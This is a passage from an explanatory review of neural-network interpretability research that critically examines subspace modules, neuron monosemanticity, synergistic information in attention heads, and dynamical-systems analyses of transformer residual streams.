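To test the subspaces, they found the nearest neighbours of each new picture or sentence in each subspace and counted how many shared the intended property. The picture scores in the table are ratios, where 1 would mean no separation. A style score of 16.1 means that neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The sentence scores run from 0, for no separation, to 1. A syntax score of 0.95 means that neighbours in the meaning subspace shared the sentence's structure only 5% as often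 as neighbours in the syntax subspace did.

| Map | Style (Swin-Base) | Content (Swin-Base) | Syntax (GPT-2 XL) | Meaning (GPT-2 XL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible linear | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Two smaller language models and most of the vision models gave broadly similar results. The exception was the ResNet family, an older design, where even invertible maps gave ratios close to 1.

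This is much weaker evidence for modules than the recurrent networks provide. According to the paper's abstract, ablation dissociates content from style and syntax from meaning, but the experiments only compared neighbours. This kind of retrieval tests what information a subspace contains, not whether the model needs it. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition but not texture judgments.

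The labels are also uncertain. Paraphrases often share words, as the team notes, so the meaning subspace may partly represent vocabulary. Sentences with the same structure can share small grammatical words, such as "through", "their" and "when" in the whale and artist sentences, so the syntax subspace may partly represent those words.

Researchers have not found voxels in brain scans that reliably separate syntax from meaning, so looking for subspaces might work better in people too. Saha and colleagues found that the meaning subspace predicted activity in the brain's language network better than the syntax subspace did, but the undivided activations predicted it best. This suggests that the network's activity reflects meaning more than syntax, but it doesn't show that the brain represents them in separate subspaces.

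### Could a flexible map find modules anywhere?

In one simple case, an invertible map can always separate the answers to two tasks, whatever network produced the activity. Suppose one weighted sum of the network's activity gives the answer to task A, and another, which is not a multiple of the first, gives the answer to task B. The map can use those two sums as coordinates. Setting the first to zero then deletes the answer to A and leaves the answer to B unchanged.

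The recurrent networks are a harder test, because the altered activity feeds back into the computation at every time step. Saha and colleagues also ran several controls to see whether their method manufactures modules:

- They tried tasks that share a computation, such as DM1 and a version of it with a delay between the stimuli. The best index for any such pair was about 0.05.
- For the motion and colour task, they replaced each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts in different directions. The average index fell from 0.26 to 0.001.
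- They trained new maps for that task after shuffling the correct answers. The average index was 0.01.
- They shuffled the content and style labels of the pictures. Retrieval in the two subspaces was then almost equally good for both properties.
- They tried to separate images of digits by content and by which digit they showed. This should be impossible, because the content determines the digit, and the method failed as expected.

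They also limited the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which a map stretches any direction. Without a limit, a map could magnify faint information until it looked like a major part of the activity. Some maps for the vision models still had condition numbers of around 10,000, though the separation appeared over a wide range of values.

The controls make it unlikely that the modules found in the recurrent networks are artifacts of the method. The evidence is weaker for the language models, because Saha and colleagues reported no test with shuffled sentence labels. Even for the pictures, that test doesn't rule out the simple case above, in which the researcher can separate two kinds of information that the model never uses separately. They also reported no such analysis of untrained networks, whose random weights can preserve a lot of information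 about the input.

### Are single neurons cleaner than researchers believed?

While Saha and colleagues argued for looking beyond single neurons, others argued for returning to them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks rarely mix unrelated concepts in one neuron. He estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

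Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons extending their original function during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now attributes this to the pointed, V-shaped outline they share.

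Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The tools and the standard have both changed since 2023, so the difference doesn't measure progress precisely.

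*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, is one of two further studies that support part of his argument. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream instead of by what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some mixed unrelated roles.

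A small share of a large model's neurons can still be many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error in each model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

### Where the claims conflict

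Much of the apparent conflict comes from two meanings of "function". Cammarata, like Shone and Dunlap, usually treats a neuron's function as a concept, while Saha and colleagues use the word for a whole task or a broad aspect of the input, such as its syntax. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. The neuron is clean because it contributes one concept, but removing it could affect answers about computing and about the Bible. A network could therefore consist almost entirely of clean neurons and still have no neuron-level modules.

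The researchers also examined different parts of the models. In the language models, Saha and colleagues used the second-to-last layer's output, averaged over tokens, while the other teams used the MLPs' hidden neurons. Permutations of a layer's output failed to separate syntax from meaning, which is unsurprising given Elhage and colleagues' point about rotating the residual stream, and this failure is little evidence about MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In the recurrent networks, each unit does apply its own nonlinear function, so the tanh result is evidence about neurons.

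Researchers disagree about how mixed the neurons in transformers are. Saha and colleagues describe most transformers as full of units that respond to combinations of features with no clear specialisation, while Cammarata argues that the features usually have something in common. Han and colleagues found that disabling small sets of MLP neurons affected one domain much more than the others, which is evidence against the idea that modules in language models exist only as subspaces. Neurons may be enough to separate broad domains, such as language and physics, but not finer divisions within language, such as syntax and meaning.

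Even if individual neurons were easy to interpret, researchers would still need to study combinations of them. Nanda worries that researchers might understand each neuron's usual role and still miss what several of them do together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they also found that using selected neurons to detect harmful text usually worked less well than using classifiers trained on labelled examples, but using selected neurons to steer models worked about as well as trained methods.

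## Measuring which parts of a model integrate information

A function may depend on several parts of a model jointly, so that no part carries the relevant information alone. In 2026, two teams applied a neuroscience method for measuring this to language models. The method shows how parts combine information but not which tasks they serve, so it can't identify functional modules by itself.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

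Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing X. If Y is a fair coin toss, the mutual information is 1 bit when X is an accurate record of that toss and 0 when X is a separate toss.

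Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two sources carry about a target. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. These amounts satisfy three equations:

- both sources together = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic
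- source 1 alone = redundant + unique to source 1
- source 2 alone = redundant + unique to source 2

If the target is a coin toss and both sources are copies of it, either copy gives the whole bit and the other adds nothing, so the information is purely redundant. Now suppose the sources are two separate tosses and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one toss still leaves the target at 50-50, but the two together determine it, so the information is purely synergistic.

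| Example | Source 1 alone | Source 2 alone | Both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The equations have only one solution in both examples if no amount can be negative. In most cases they have more than one, because there are four unknowns and fewer equations, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy. A common one, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets redundancy equal to the information from the less informative source.

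### Following information through time

*Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to parts that change over time. The sources are two parts at one moment, and the targets are the same two parts one step later. Information can start in any of four forms (redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second part, or synergistic) and end in any of them, which gives 16 amounts. For example, information that was unique to one part may become redundant, meaning that both parts now carry it.

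The studies of language models use two of the 16: redundancy that stays redundant, and synergy that stays synergistic. Synergy persists, for example, in a machine that tosses two coins again at every step but always preserves whether they match. One coin alone gives no information about what comes next, but the two together show whether the next pair will match, which is 1 bit of persistent synergy.

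Researchers compute these quantities for pairs because larger groups quickly become unmanageable. Even without the time dimension, there are 4 separate amounts for two sources, 18 for three and nearly 8 million for six. A model with 300 attention heads has only 44,850 pairs.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used this method to compare the layers of language models. Their procedure had five steps:

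1. They chose the parts. These were attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite.
2. They gave each model 60 prompts in six categories, which ranged from correcting "He go to school every day" to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. The model wrote 100 tokens in reply to each.
3. At every token, they recorded the length of each part's output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates). Each part therefore had a time series of 100 numbers per prompt.
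4. They computed persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of parts and averaged them over the prompts.
5. They averaged each part's values over all its pairs, ranked the parts by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

A head that ranks 250th from the bottom for synergy and 40th for redundancy has a score of 210. The scores in a model always add up to zero, so some parts will look synergistic and others redundant in any model, even an untrained one. The informative result is where the high-scoring parts are. A positive score doesn't mean that a part has more synergy than redundancy, as *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* points out when it ranks brain regions the same way.

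The highest-scoring parts were in the middle layers, while the early and late layers scored low. This pattern appeared in all the model families, whether the parts were heads or experts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core. They note that the pattern fits other evidence that early layers assemble tokens into words, middle layers do more abstract processing, and late layers prepare the next token.

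To check whether the arch comes from the transformer design itself, they examined copies of Pythia-1B that its developers had saved throughout training. The earliest copies had no arch, and it formed gradually during training. The studies of co-active units lacked this kind of comparison, though this one covers only one model.

### Damaging and training the core

The team then tested whether the synergistic parts matter. They removed parts one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In all four models tested, removing parts in this order changed the probabilities more than removing them in random order. In a separate test, adding random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of parts lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark more than adding noise to random parts did, and adding noise to redundant parts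 lowered it the least.

They also trained only half the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of half. In reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or the most redundant half (about 5.0). In supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. The team's explanation is that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which needs synergy, while supervised training promotes memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the model.

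Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within each group. Here the spread is between runs of the same experiment, so a value of 5.0 means the difference was consistent across runs, but the gain in accuracy could still be small. The supervised runs also used a different dataset from the reinforcement learning runs, so the kind of training may not explain the contrast.

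A bigger problem is that the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers. Damaging them therefore mostly damages the middle layers, which might matter most for reasons unrelated to synergy. The random heads came from the whole model, so they don't control for this. A better control would compare the effects of damaging high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer.

### A second team's results

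In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families while the models answered ten school mathematics problems. Synergistic heads were again concentrated away from the outermost layers. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing synergistic heads lowered accuracy most, removing random heads lowered it less, and removing redundant heads affected it least.

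The arch did not always fit neatly within the middle layers. The synergistic region began early in Qwen3-4B, synergistic and redundant heads alternated in Llama, and the pattern was broad and noisy in Gemma. When Zhang and colleagues measured the MLPs alone, they found a gradual shift from redundancy to synergy instead of a clear band in the middle. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not measure MLPs outside the experts, so their profile covers only part of the computation in a standard transformer.

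Zhang's team also tested what the middle layers represent. They gave models word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule, and trained a classifier to identify the rule from what each layer added to the residual stream. A classifier trained on one set of words worked best on the other set when it used the middle layers, so those layers carry information about the pattern that doesn't depend on the words. But skipping a middle layer generally disturbed later layers more than skipping an outer one, which strengthens the suspicion that the ablation results reflect depth more than synergy.

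### The parallel with the brain

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues modelled their method on a 2022 study by Luppi and colleagues, which examined pairs of 232 regions of the human brain. *Gradients of O-information highlight synergy and redundancy in physiological applications* summarises the study as finding that redundancy was most prominent in sensory and motor areas, while synergy was relatively stronger in the default mode network and in frontal and parietal control areas. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* adds that humans have a higher share of synergistic interactions than macaques but a similar share of redundant ones.

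The proposed parallel matches early layers with sensory areas, middle layers with association cortex and late layers with motor areas. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also built two networks from the parts of each model, weighting the link between each pair of parts by their synergy in one network and by their redundancy in the other. In both models and brains, the synergy network had short paths between its members, while the redundancy network divided into clusters. They conclude that synergistic processing may be a fundamental property of intelligence.

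The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Parts near an input may be redundant because they all respond to the same input, and parts near an output because they all contribute to the same response. Any trained system with an input and an output might then have an arch. The underlying processes also differ, since brain regions influence each other in both directions, while in a model, information about a single token moves only from earlier to later layers. Zhang and colleagues explicitly make no claim that models and brains are equivalent.

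### What "emergence" means in this framework

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in their position paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, that researchers should use synergy to decide when an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. Researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models get larger, but the apparent jump can depend on how they score the test. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. The parts can be attention heads, separate AI agents, or a person and an AI system working together.

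One of their tests uses a quantity V that describes the whole system:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − the sum, over all parts, of I(part now; V later)

For the machine that preserves whether two coins match, let V be whether they match. V predicts its own future perfectly, and neither coin alone predicts that future at all, so Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If ten parts each held a copy of V instead, Ψ would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits. A positive Ψ indicates synergy, but synergy can also be present when Ψ is negative, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every part that has it.

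The definition makes claims of emergence testable, but even the exclusive-or of two coin flips satisfies it, and nothing about that is surprising or intelligent. Synergy also doesn't guarantee success. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten AI agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted a group's success by itself, but the combination did.

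The paper presents the synergistic core as a worked example, but this is not independent support, because Rosas is an author of both papers. However, the paper's guidelines are stricter than the core study's methods. Researchers who follow them try a second definition of redundancy and compare their results with data in which they have broken the links between parts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report neither check.

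### Does the measure detect integration?

Different definitions of redundancy can give different amounts of synergy. Suppose the target is 1 only if two fair coins both land heads. Together the coins give 0.81 bits of information about the target, and each alone gives 0.31. MMI counts 0.31 bits as redundant and the remaining 0.50 as synergistic. Another definition, which Riedl and Rosas work through, gives only 0.31 bits of synergy. *Synergistic information in a dynamical model implemented on the human structural connectome* (2020) notes that MMI and one of the main alternatives agree when the variables follow bell curves. The lengths of attention heads' outputs may not follow bell curves, since they can never be negative.

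Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, identified a more serious problem with MMI. He compared a system like the coin machine with two unconnected parts that each alternate between 0 and 1. MMI gives both systems no redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the alternating parts don't interact. That 1 bit includes all the synergy in the present state. If we count only persistent synergy, as the language-model studies do, MMI gives the unconnected parts 2 bits and the coin machine 1 bit.

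This matters because a head whose output length is easy to predict from its own past, but unrelated to other heads, could have high synergy and low redundancy. It would then rank among the most "integrated" parts of the model. The arch might therefore show only that middle-layer heads vary more independently of each other. The comparison with early copies of Pythia doesn't rule this out, because training could also change how predictable each head is. (The core study's methods section gives an older redundancy formula, while Riedl and Rosas state that the study used MMI. Both formulas find 1 bit of synergy in Varley's unconnected parts.)

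A researcher can check for this by shifting one head's time series relative to the other's, which keeps each series intact but breaks the link between them. If the synergy remains, it doesn't come from an interaction. When Varley did this with 1,000 pairs of regions from one person's brain scans, synergy increased in many of the pairs. The parallel with the brain may therefore partly reflect a flaw shared by both analyses.

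Measuring pairs can also miss integration among larger groups. If a target depends on whether three coins show an odd number of heads, any two coins give no information about it, but all three determine it. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* found synergistic groups of brain regions that pairwise correlations did not reveal. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) found that groups of three attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT were redundant, which agrees with the pairwise results for early layers.

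Interventions test more directly whether parts work together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 attention heads in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Three heads had almost no effect individually but contributed in pairs. The strongest synergy was between heads that continue earlier patterns and heads that suppress the repeated name (0.383, with a redundancy of 0.003). This method measures joint effects on the answer, which can't be determined from the lengths of two output vectors. However, testing every combination is feasible only for a small set of heads.

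### Integration is not self-monitoring

Synergy measures integration and is not itself evidence of self-monitoring. An exclusive-or gate combines two inputs without representing anything about its own operation. Similarly, a model's middle layers could combine grammar, facts and context without representing how reliable the result is. Luppi and colleagues connect the brain's synergistic regions with a global workspace, but synergy in a model's middle layers doesn't show that the model has one.

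Information decomposition could still help researchers study self-monitoring if they chose a different target. They could test whether several heads jointly carry information about whether the model's answer is wrong, beyond what the prompt and the answer already reveal. They would then need to change that information and check whether the model's confidence or behaviour also changed.

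## Activity across layers as a dynamical system

Information decomposition compares a model's parts two at a time. Neuroscientists also treat the activity of a whole population of cells as a single state and study how that state changes over time. Several teams have tried this on language models, usually treating each layer as a moment in time.

### A population of cells as a moving point

The firing rates of 100 recorded cells at any moment are the coordinates of one point in a 100-dimensional space. As the rates change, the point traces a path, or trajectory. Because the cells vary together, the trajectory often stays close to a surface with only a few dimensions. Working out what this coordinated activity computes is an emerging challenge, according to *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020).

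A fixed point is a state that doesn't change once the system reaches it. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* defines an attractor as a set of states that a system tends towards from a variety of starting positions. Attractors could make memory reliable. According to *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), they correct errors, because activity that noise has pushed off course moves back to the nearest attractor.

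To establish that a state is an attractor, researchers need to show that activity converges on it from different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion* reports activity in the sea slug *Aplysia* that met both criteria. During the activity that drives crawling, the neurons' joint state followed a slowly decaying spiral in every animal, although individual neurons took part to different degrees each time.

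Many recordings fall short of this standard. *Attracting Dynamics of Frontal Cortex Ensembles during Memory-Guided Decision-Making* found that activity slowed down in certain states and kept returning to them, but could not rule out that sights, smells or movements were holding it there.

### Reverse-engineering recurrent networks

Recurrent networks suit this approach because they apply the same weights at every time step. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed a way to find their fixed points. If F(x) is the speed and direction in which the network's state x is changing, the method has three steps:

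1. Define q(x) = ½|F(x)|², which is zero only at a fixed point.
2. Start from a state the network visits and adjust it to make q as small as possible. Repeat from many other states. This finds fixed points and also "slow points", where the state barely moves.
3. Approximate the network near each point with a linear system, and check which small disturbances grow and which die away.

Running the network forwards usually finds attractors but not saddle points, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few.

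Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Pulses of +1 or −1 arrived on three inputs, and each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. They searched for the network's fixed points and found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of signs, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. Nobody had designed the mechanism for switching between memories, which the researchers observed by gradually strengthening a pulse. The state passed closer and closer to a saddle until it crossed to a different memory.

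In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive. The fixed points lay roughly along a line. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, words like "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect, so the position on the line was a running tally of positive and negative words. The slowest-fading pattern of activity lasted about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the average review in one dataset had about 175 words. The same mechanism appeared in four kinds of recurrent network.

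### Layers in place of time

A transformer has no state that it updates in this way within one token, but its residual stream changes from layer to layer:

h₍ₗ₊₁₎ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the stream as it enters layer l, and fₗ is everything the layer adds to it. If a researcher changes hₗ by a small amount δ, the stream leaving the layer changes by approximately Jδ, where J = I + ∂fₗ/∂hₗ. J is the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes. It includes the identity matrix I because the stream also passes through the layer unchanged.

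A nudge along an eigenvector of J grows if the eigenvalue's size is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a ± bi, and each pair corresponds to a plane. In suitable coordinates, each application of the map rotates nudges within that plane and multiplies their length by √(a² + b²).

For example, take an invented layer with a two-dimensional stream (x, y):

- new x = x − 0.1x² − 0.6y
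- new y = y + 0.6x − 0.2y

The layer sends (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.6). Near (1, 0), J has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and its eigenvalues are 0.8 ± 0.6i. Each has size √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so a nudge should keep its length and turn by 37 degrees. If we nudge the input to (1.1, 0), the output becomes (0.979, 0.66). The nudge of (0.1, 0) has become (0.079, 0.06), close to the predicted (0.08, 0.06).

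### Continuity, acceleration and loops in Llama

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They took measurements before every attention stage and every MLP, which gave 64 steps for each of the stream's 4,096 units.

Across passages, a unit's activation correlated strongly with its activation one step later (above 0.8 even in the earliest layers). Each step adds to the old value without removing it, which can by itself produce a high correlation. If the addition were uncorrelated with the old value and had half its standard deviation, the correlation would be 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. Fernando and Guitchounts find the strong correlation surprising because a single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything.

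The stream also accelerated. The distance it moved per step stayed fairly level at first and rose most steeply in the last third of the model. The activations grew too, and successive vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions, so the longer steps don't mean that late layers transform the representation more.

The team then plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change across layers. The average unit made 10.7 loops, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They liken the loops to unstable periodic orbits, but the evidence for this is weak. A point on such a plot moves right while the activation rises and left while it falls, so any activation that fluctuates smoothly traces loops. A fairer control would use random series that vary as smoothly as the real ones.

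Their test for attractors was an intervention:

1. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which the stream varied most, and laid a grid of about 10 by 10 points over that plane.
2. They converted each point back into a full 4,096-dimensional vector and substituted it for the stream at a chosen layer.
3. They followed the stream for the next 12 steps and compared it with the undisturbed path.

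Streams disturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned towards the normal path more reliably than those disturbed at layer 0 or layer 31. These results fit poorly with the paper's abstract, which places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. The test also used only one prompt ("I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."), and the substituted vectors lay entirely within the two-dimensional plane. It is a reasonable first experiment, but it provides much weaker evidence than the work on *Aplysia*.

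### Layer maps and communities of units

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They also analysed OLMo before training and partway through it.

About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which the paper interprets as rotation at every depth. However, this percentage alone doesn't show what training did, because a random matrix with 4,096 rows has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are also complex.

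Their other measurements are more informative. Non-normal maps can temporarily enlarge a nudge even when all their eigenvalues are below 1. For example, if new x = 0.5x + 2y and new y = 0.5y, both eigenvalues are 0.5, yet a nudge of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), about twice as long, before later repetitions shrink it. One measure of non-normality compares the directions a layer responds to most with the directions in which it produces its largest outputs. It is 1 for a symmetric map and about 0.016 if the two sets are unrelated. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Without the contribution from the stream passing through unchanged, the measure stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, so that contribution explains much of the late symmetry. In OLMo, training lowered the middle-layer average from 0.95 to 0.65.

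Multiplying the maps together shows how a small change at the first layer affects the last. In Llama, the combined map had an effective rank of 6.7, so its effects were about as concentrated as if they were spread equally over seven directions. OLMo's effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after it. When the researchers removed the non-normal part of each map but kept the eigenvalues, Llama's effective rank rose from 7 to 45, so the concentration depends heavily on non-normality. Weaker directions can still affect the output, and different inputs have different maps, so this result doesn't mean that Llama uses only seven features. The calculation also used a single token at each layer, so it left out everything attention brings in from other tokens.

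In the same study, Fernando and Guitchounts looked for communities of units by linking each unit to the 20 whose activity correlated most strongly with its own, positively or negatively. This gave between 6 and 87 communities at each step. The communities captured more of each layer's map than random groups of the same sizes did, but this advantage was largest in OLMo before training. The researchers therefore recommend an untrained baseline for all such work.

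Training did change the effect of nudging units with links to several communities. In OLMo, nudging these units had a significantly larger effect than nudging other units in 0 of 32 layers before training, 14 partway through and 24 at the end. The same was true in 16 of Llama's layers. In Gemma, the effect was larger than for other units in 4 of 42 layers and smaller in 13.

### Three phases and the turning of the path

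Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, followed 150 short prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They usually averaged the stream over all tokens, and they took their measurements in the full space rather than from a two-dimensional plot.

They divide the layers into three phases according to how similar the stream's direction is before and after each layer. The figures are cosine similarities for GPT-2, where 1 means the same direction:

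| Phase | Layers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | First quarter | 0.35–0.55 |
| Elaboration | Middle half | 0.70–0.85 |
| Output preparation | Last quarter | 0.60–0.70 |

In untrained models the similarity stayed above 0.92 throughout, so the phases come from training.

Prompts from the same category, such as animals, also moved closer together relative to other prompts in the middle and late layers. Pandey and colleagues call this attractor-like, but they didn't disturb the stream to see whether it returned, and a model that only classified its inputs would show the same clustering.

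The path turned by an average of 41 to 48 degrees per layer for reasoning prompts, and by 15 to 18 degrees for variations such as "a cat" and "the cat". The researchers suggest that turning reflects the complexity of the computation. But the reasoning prompts were also longer and grammatically richer, so the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning.

Representations of the ambiguous word "bank" in river and money contexts also moved about five times further apart, starting roughly a fifth of the way through each model. The plot's caption attributes its ratio to "mock data", so this result needs checking.

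### Larger models and paths through generated text

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, uses a different kind of time. He recorded the last layer's state at each token while Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B wrote out their reasoning, and collected more than 25,000 trajectories. One of his measurements is the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variation:

| Domain | 8B model | 70B model |
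|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Code | 115 | 92 |

Anderson concludes that scale "crystallises" legal reasoning while leaving mathematics and science almost unchanged. But he calculated these numbers from the states just before the model began to write, so they describe how it represents the questions, not the path its reasoning takes. Three of the values are also exactly 501, which suggests that the calculation has a ceiling. A better measure of the path is how closely the overall movement from first to last state agrees across problems. For law, this agreement rose from 0.72 to 0.94.

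In every domain and both models, successive steps had an average cosine similarity of about −0.4, so each step partly reversed the one before. If A, B and C are the states at three successive tokens, the steps from A to B and from B to C share B, as the end of one and the start of the other. This gives an average of about −0.5 even if the states are completely unrelated. The last layer's state mostly serves to predict the next token, and neighbouring tokens are often very different, so a value near −0.4 is unsurprising. This explanation is simpler than Anderson's, which is that attention and MLPs pull in opposite directions.

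### Smooth flow, oscillation and attractors

| Study | Time | Movement found | Disturbed the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) | Layers | Curved path; loops in single units | Yes, with one prompt |
| Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) | Layers | Nudges concentrate in a few directions | No, calculated from layer maps |
| Pandey and colleagues | Layers | Moderate turns; related prompts converge | No |
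| Anderson | Generated tokens | Successive steps partly reverse | No |

Anderson's zigzags are compatible with the smoother paths that Pandey and colleagues found, because a model could move smoothly through its layers at each token and still end up at a very different point for the next token. Complex eigenvalues are also compatible with smooth paths, since they describe what happens to a small change in the activity, while the path itself depends on what each layer adds.

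In the studies of layers, early layers change the stream's direction more than middle layers do. The results differ for the final layers, where Pandey and colleagues found a renewed change of direction but the 2025 study of Llama found that similarity kept rising.

The evidence on attractors conflicts more seriously. Disturbances should die away near an attractor. But in Llama's middle layers, where the 2025 study saw the stream recover from disturbances, the 2026 study found that 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1. The stream may recover from some large disturbances while small ones in other directions grow.

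### Where the analogy with time breaks down

A recurrent network applies the same rule repeatedly, while each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. A fixed point of one layer may therefore not be a fixed point of the next, and the eigenvalues of separate layers don't determine their combined effect. For example, the non-normal map above could alternate with its mirror image, new x = 0.5x and new y = 2x + 0.5y. Repeating either map alone would eventually shrink every nudge, but alternating them makes some nudges grow about 4.5-fold every two layers.

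Attractors also describe where a system ends up if it runs for long enough, and Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers. A disturbance that shrank by 5% per layer would still have 19% of its original size at the end. Attention can bring in information from other tokens at every layer, so a stream that returns to its usual path may be following the input. The same problem arises with recordings from frontal cortex.

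Two-dimensional plots can also mislead. PCA turns even a long random walk in many dimensions into a smooth arc, because positions at nearby steps are more alike than positions at distant ones. The residual stream is a running sum of updates, so it could produce a similar curve without any organised flow. Measurements in the full space avoid this problem, and comparisons with random walks and untrained models would show how much of a curve they leave unexplained.

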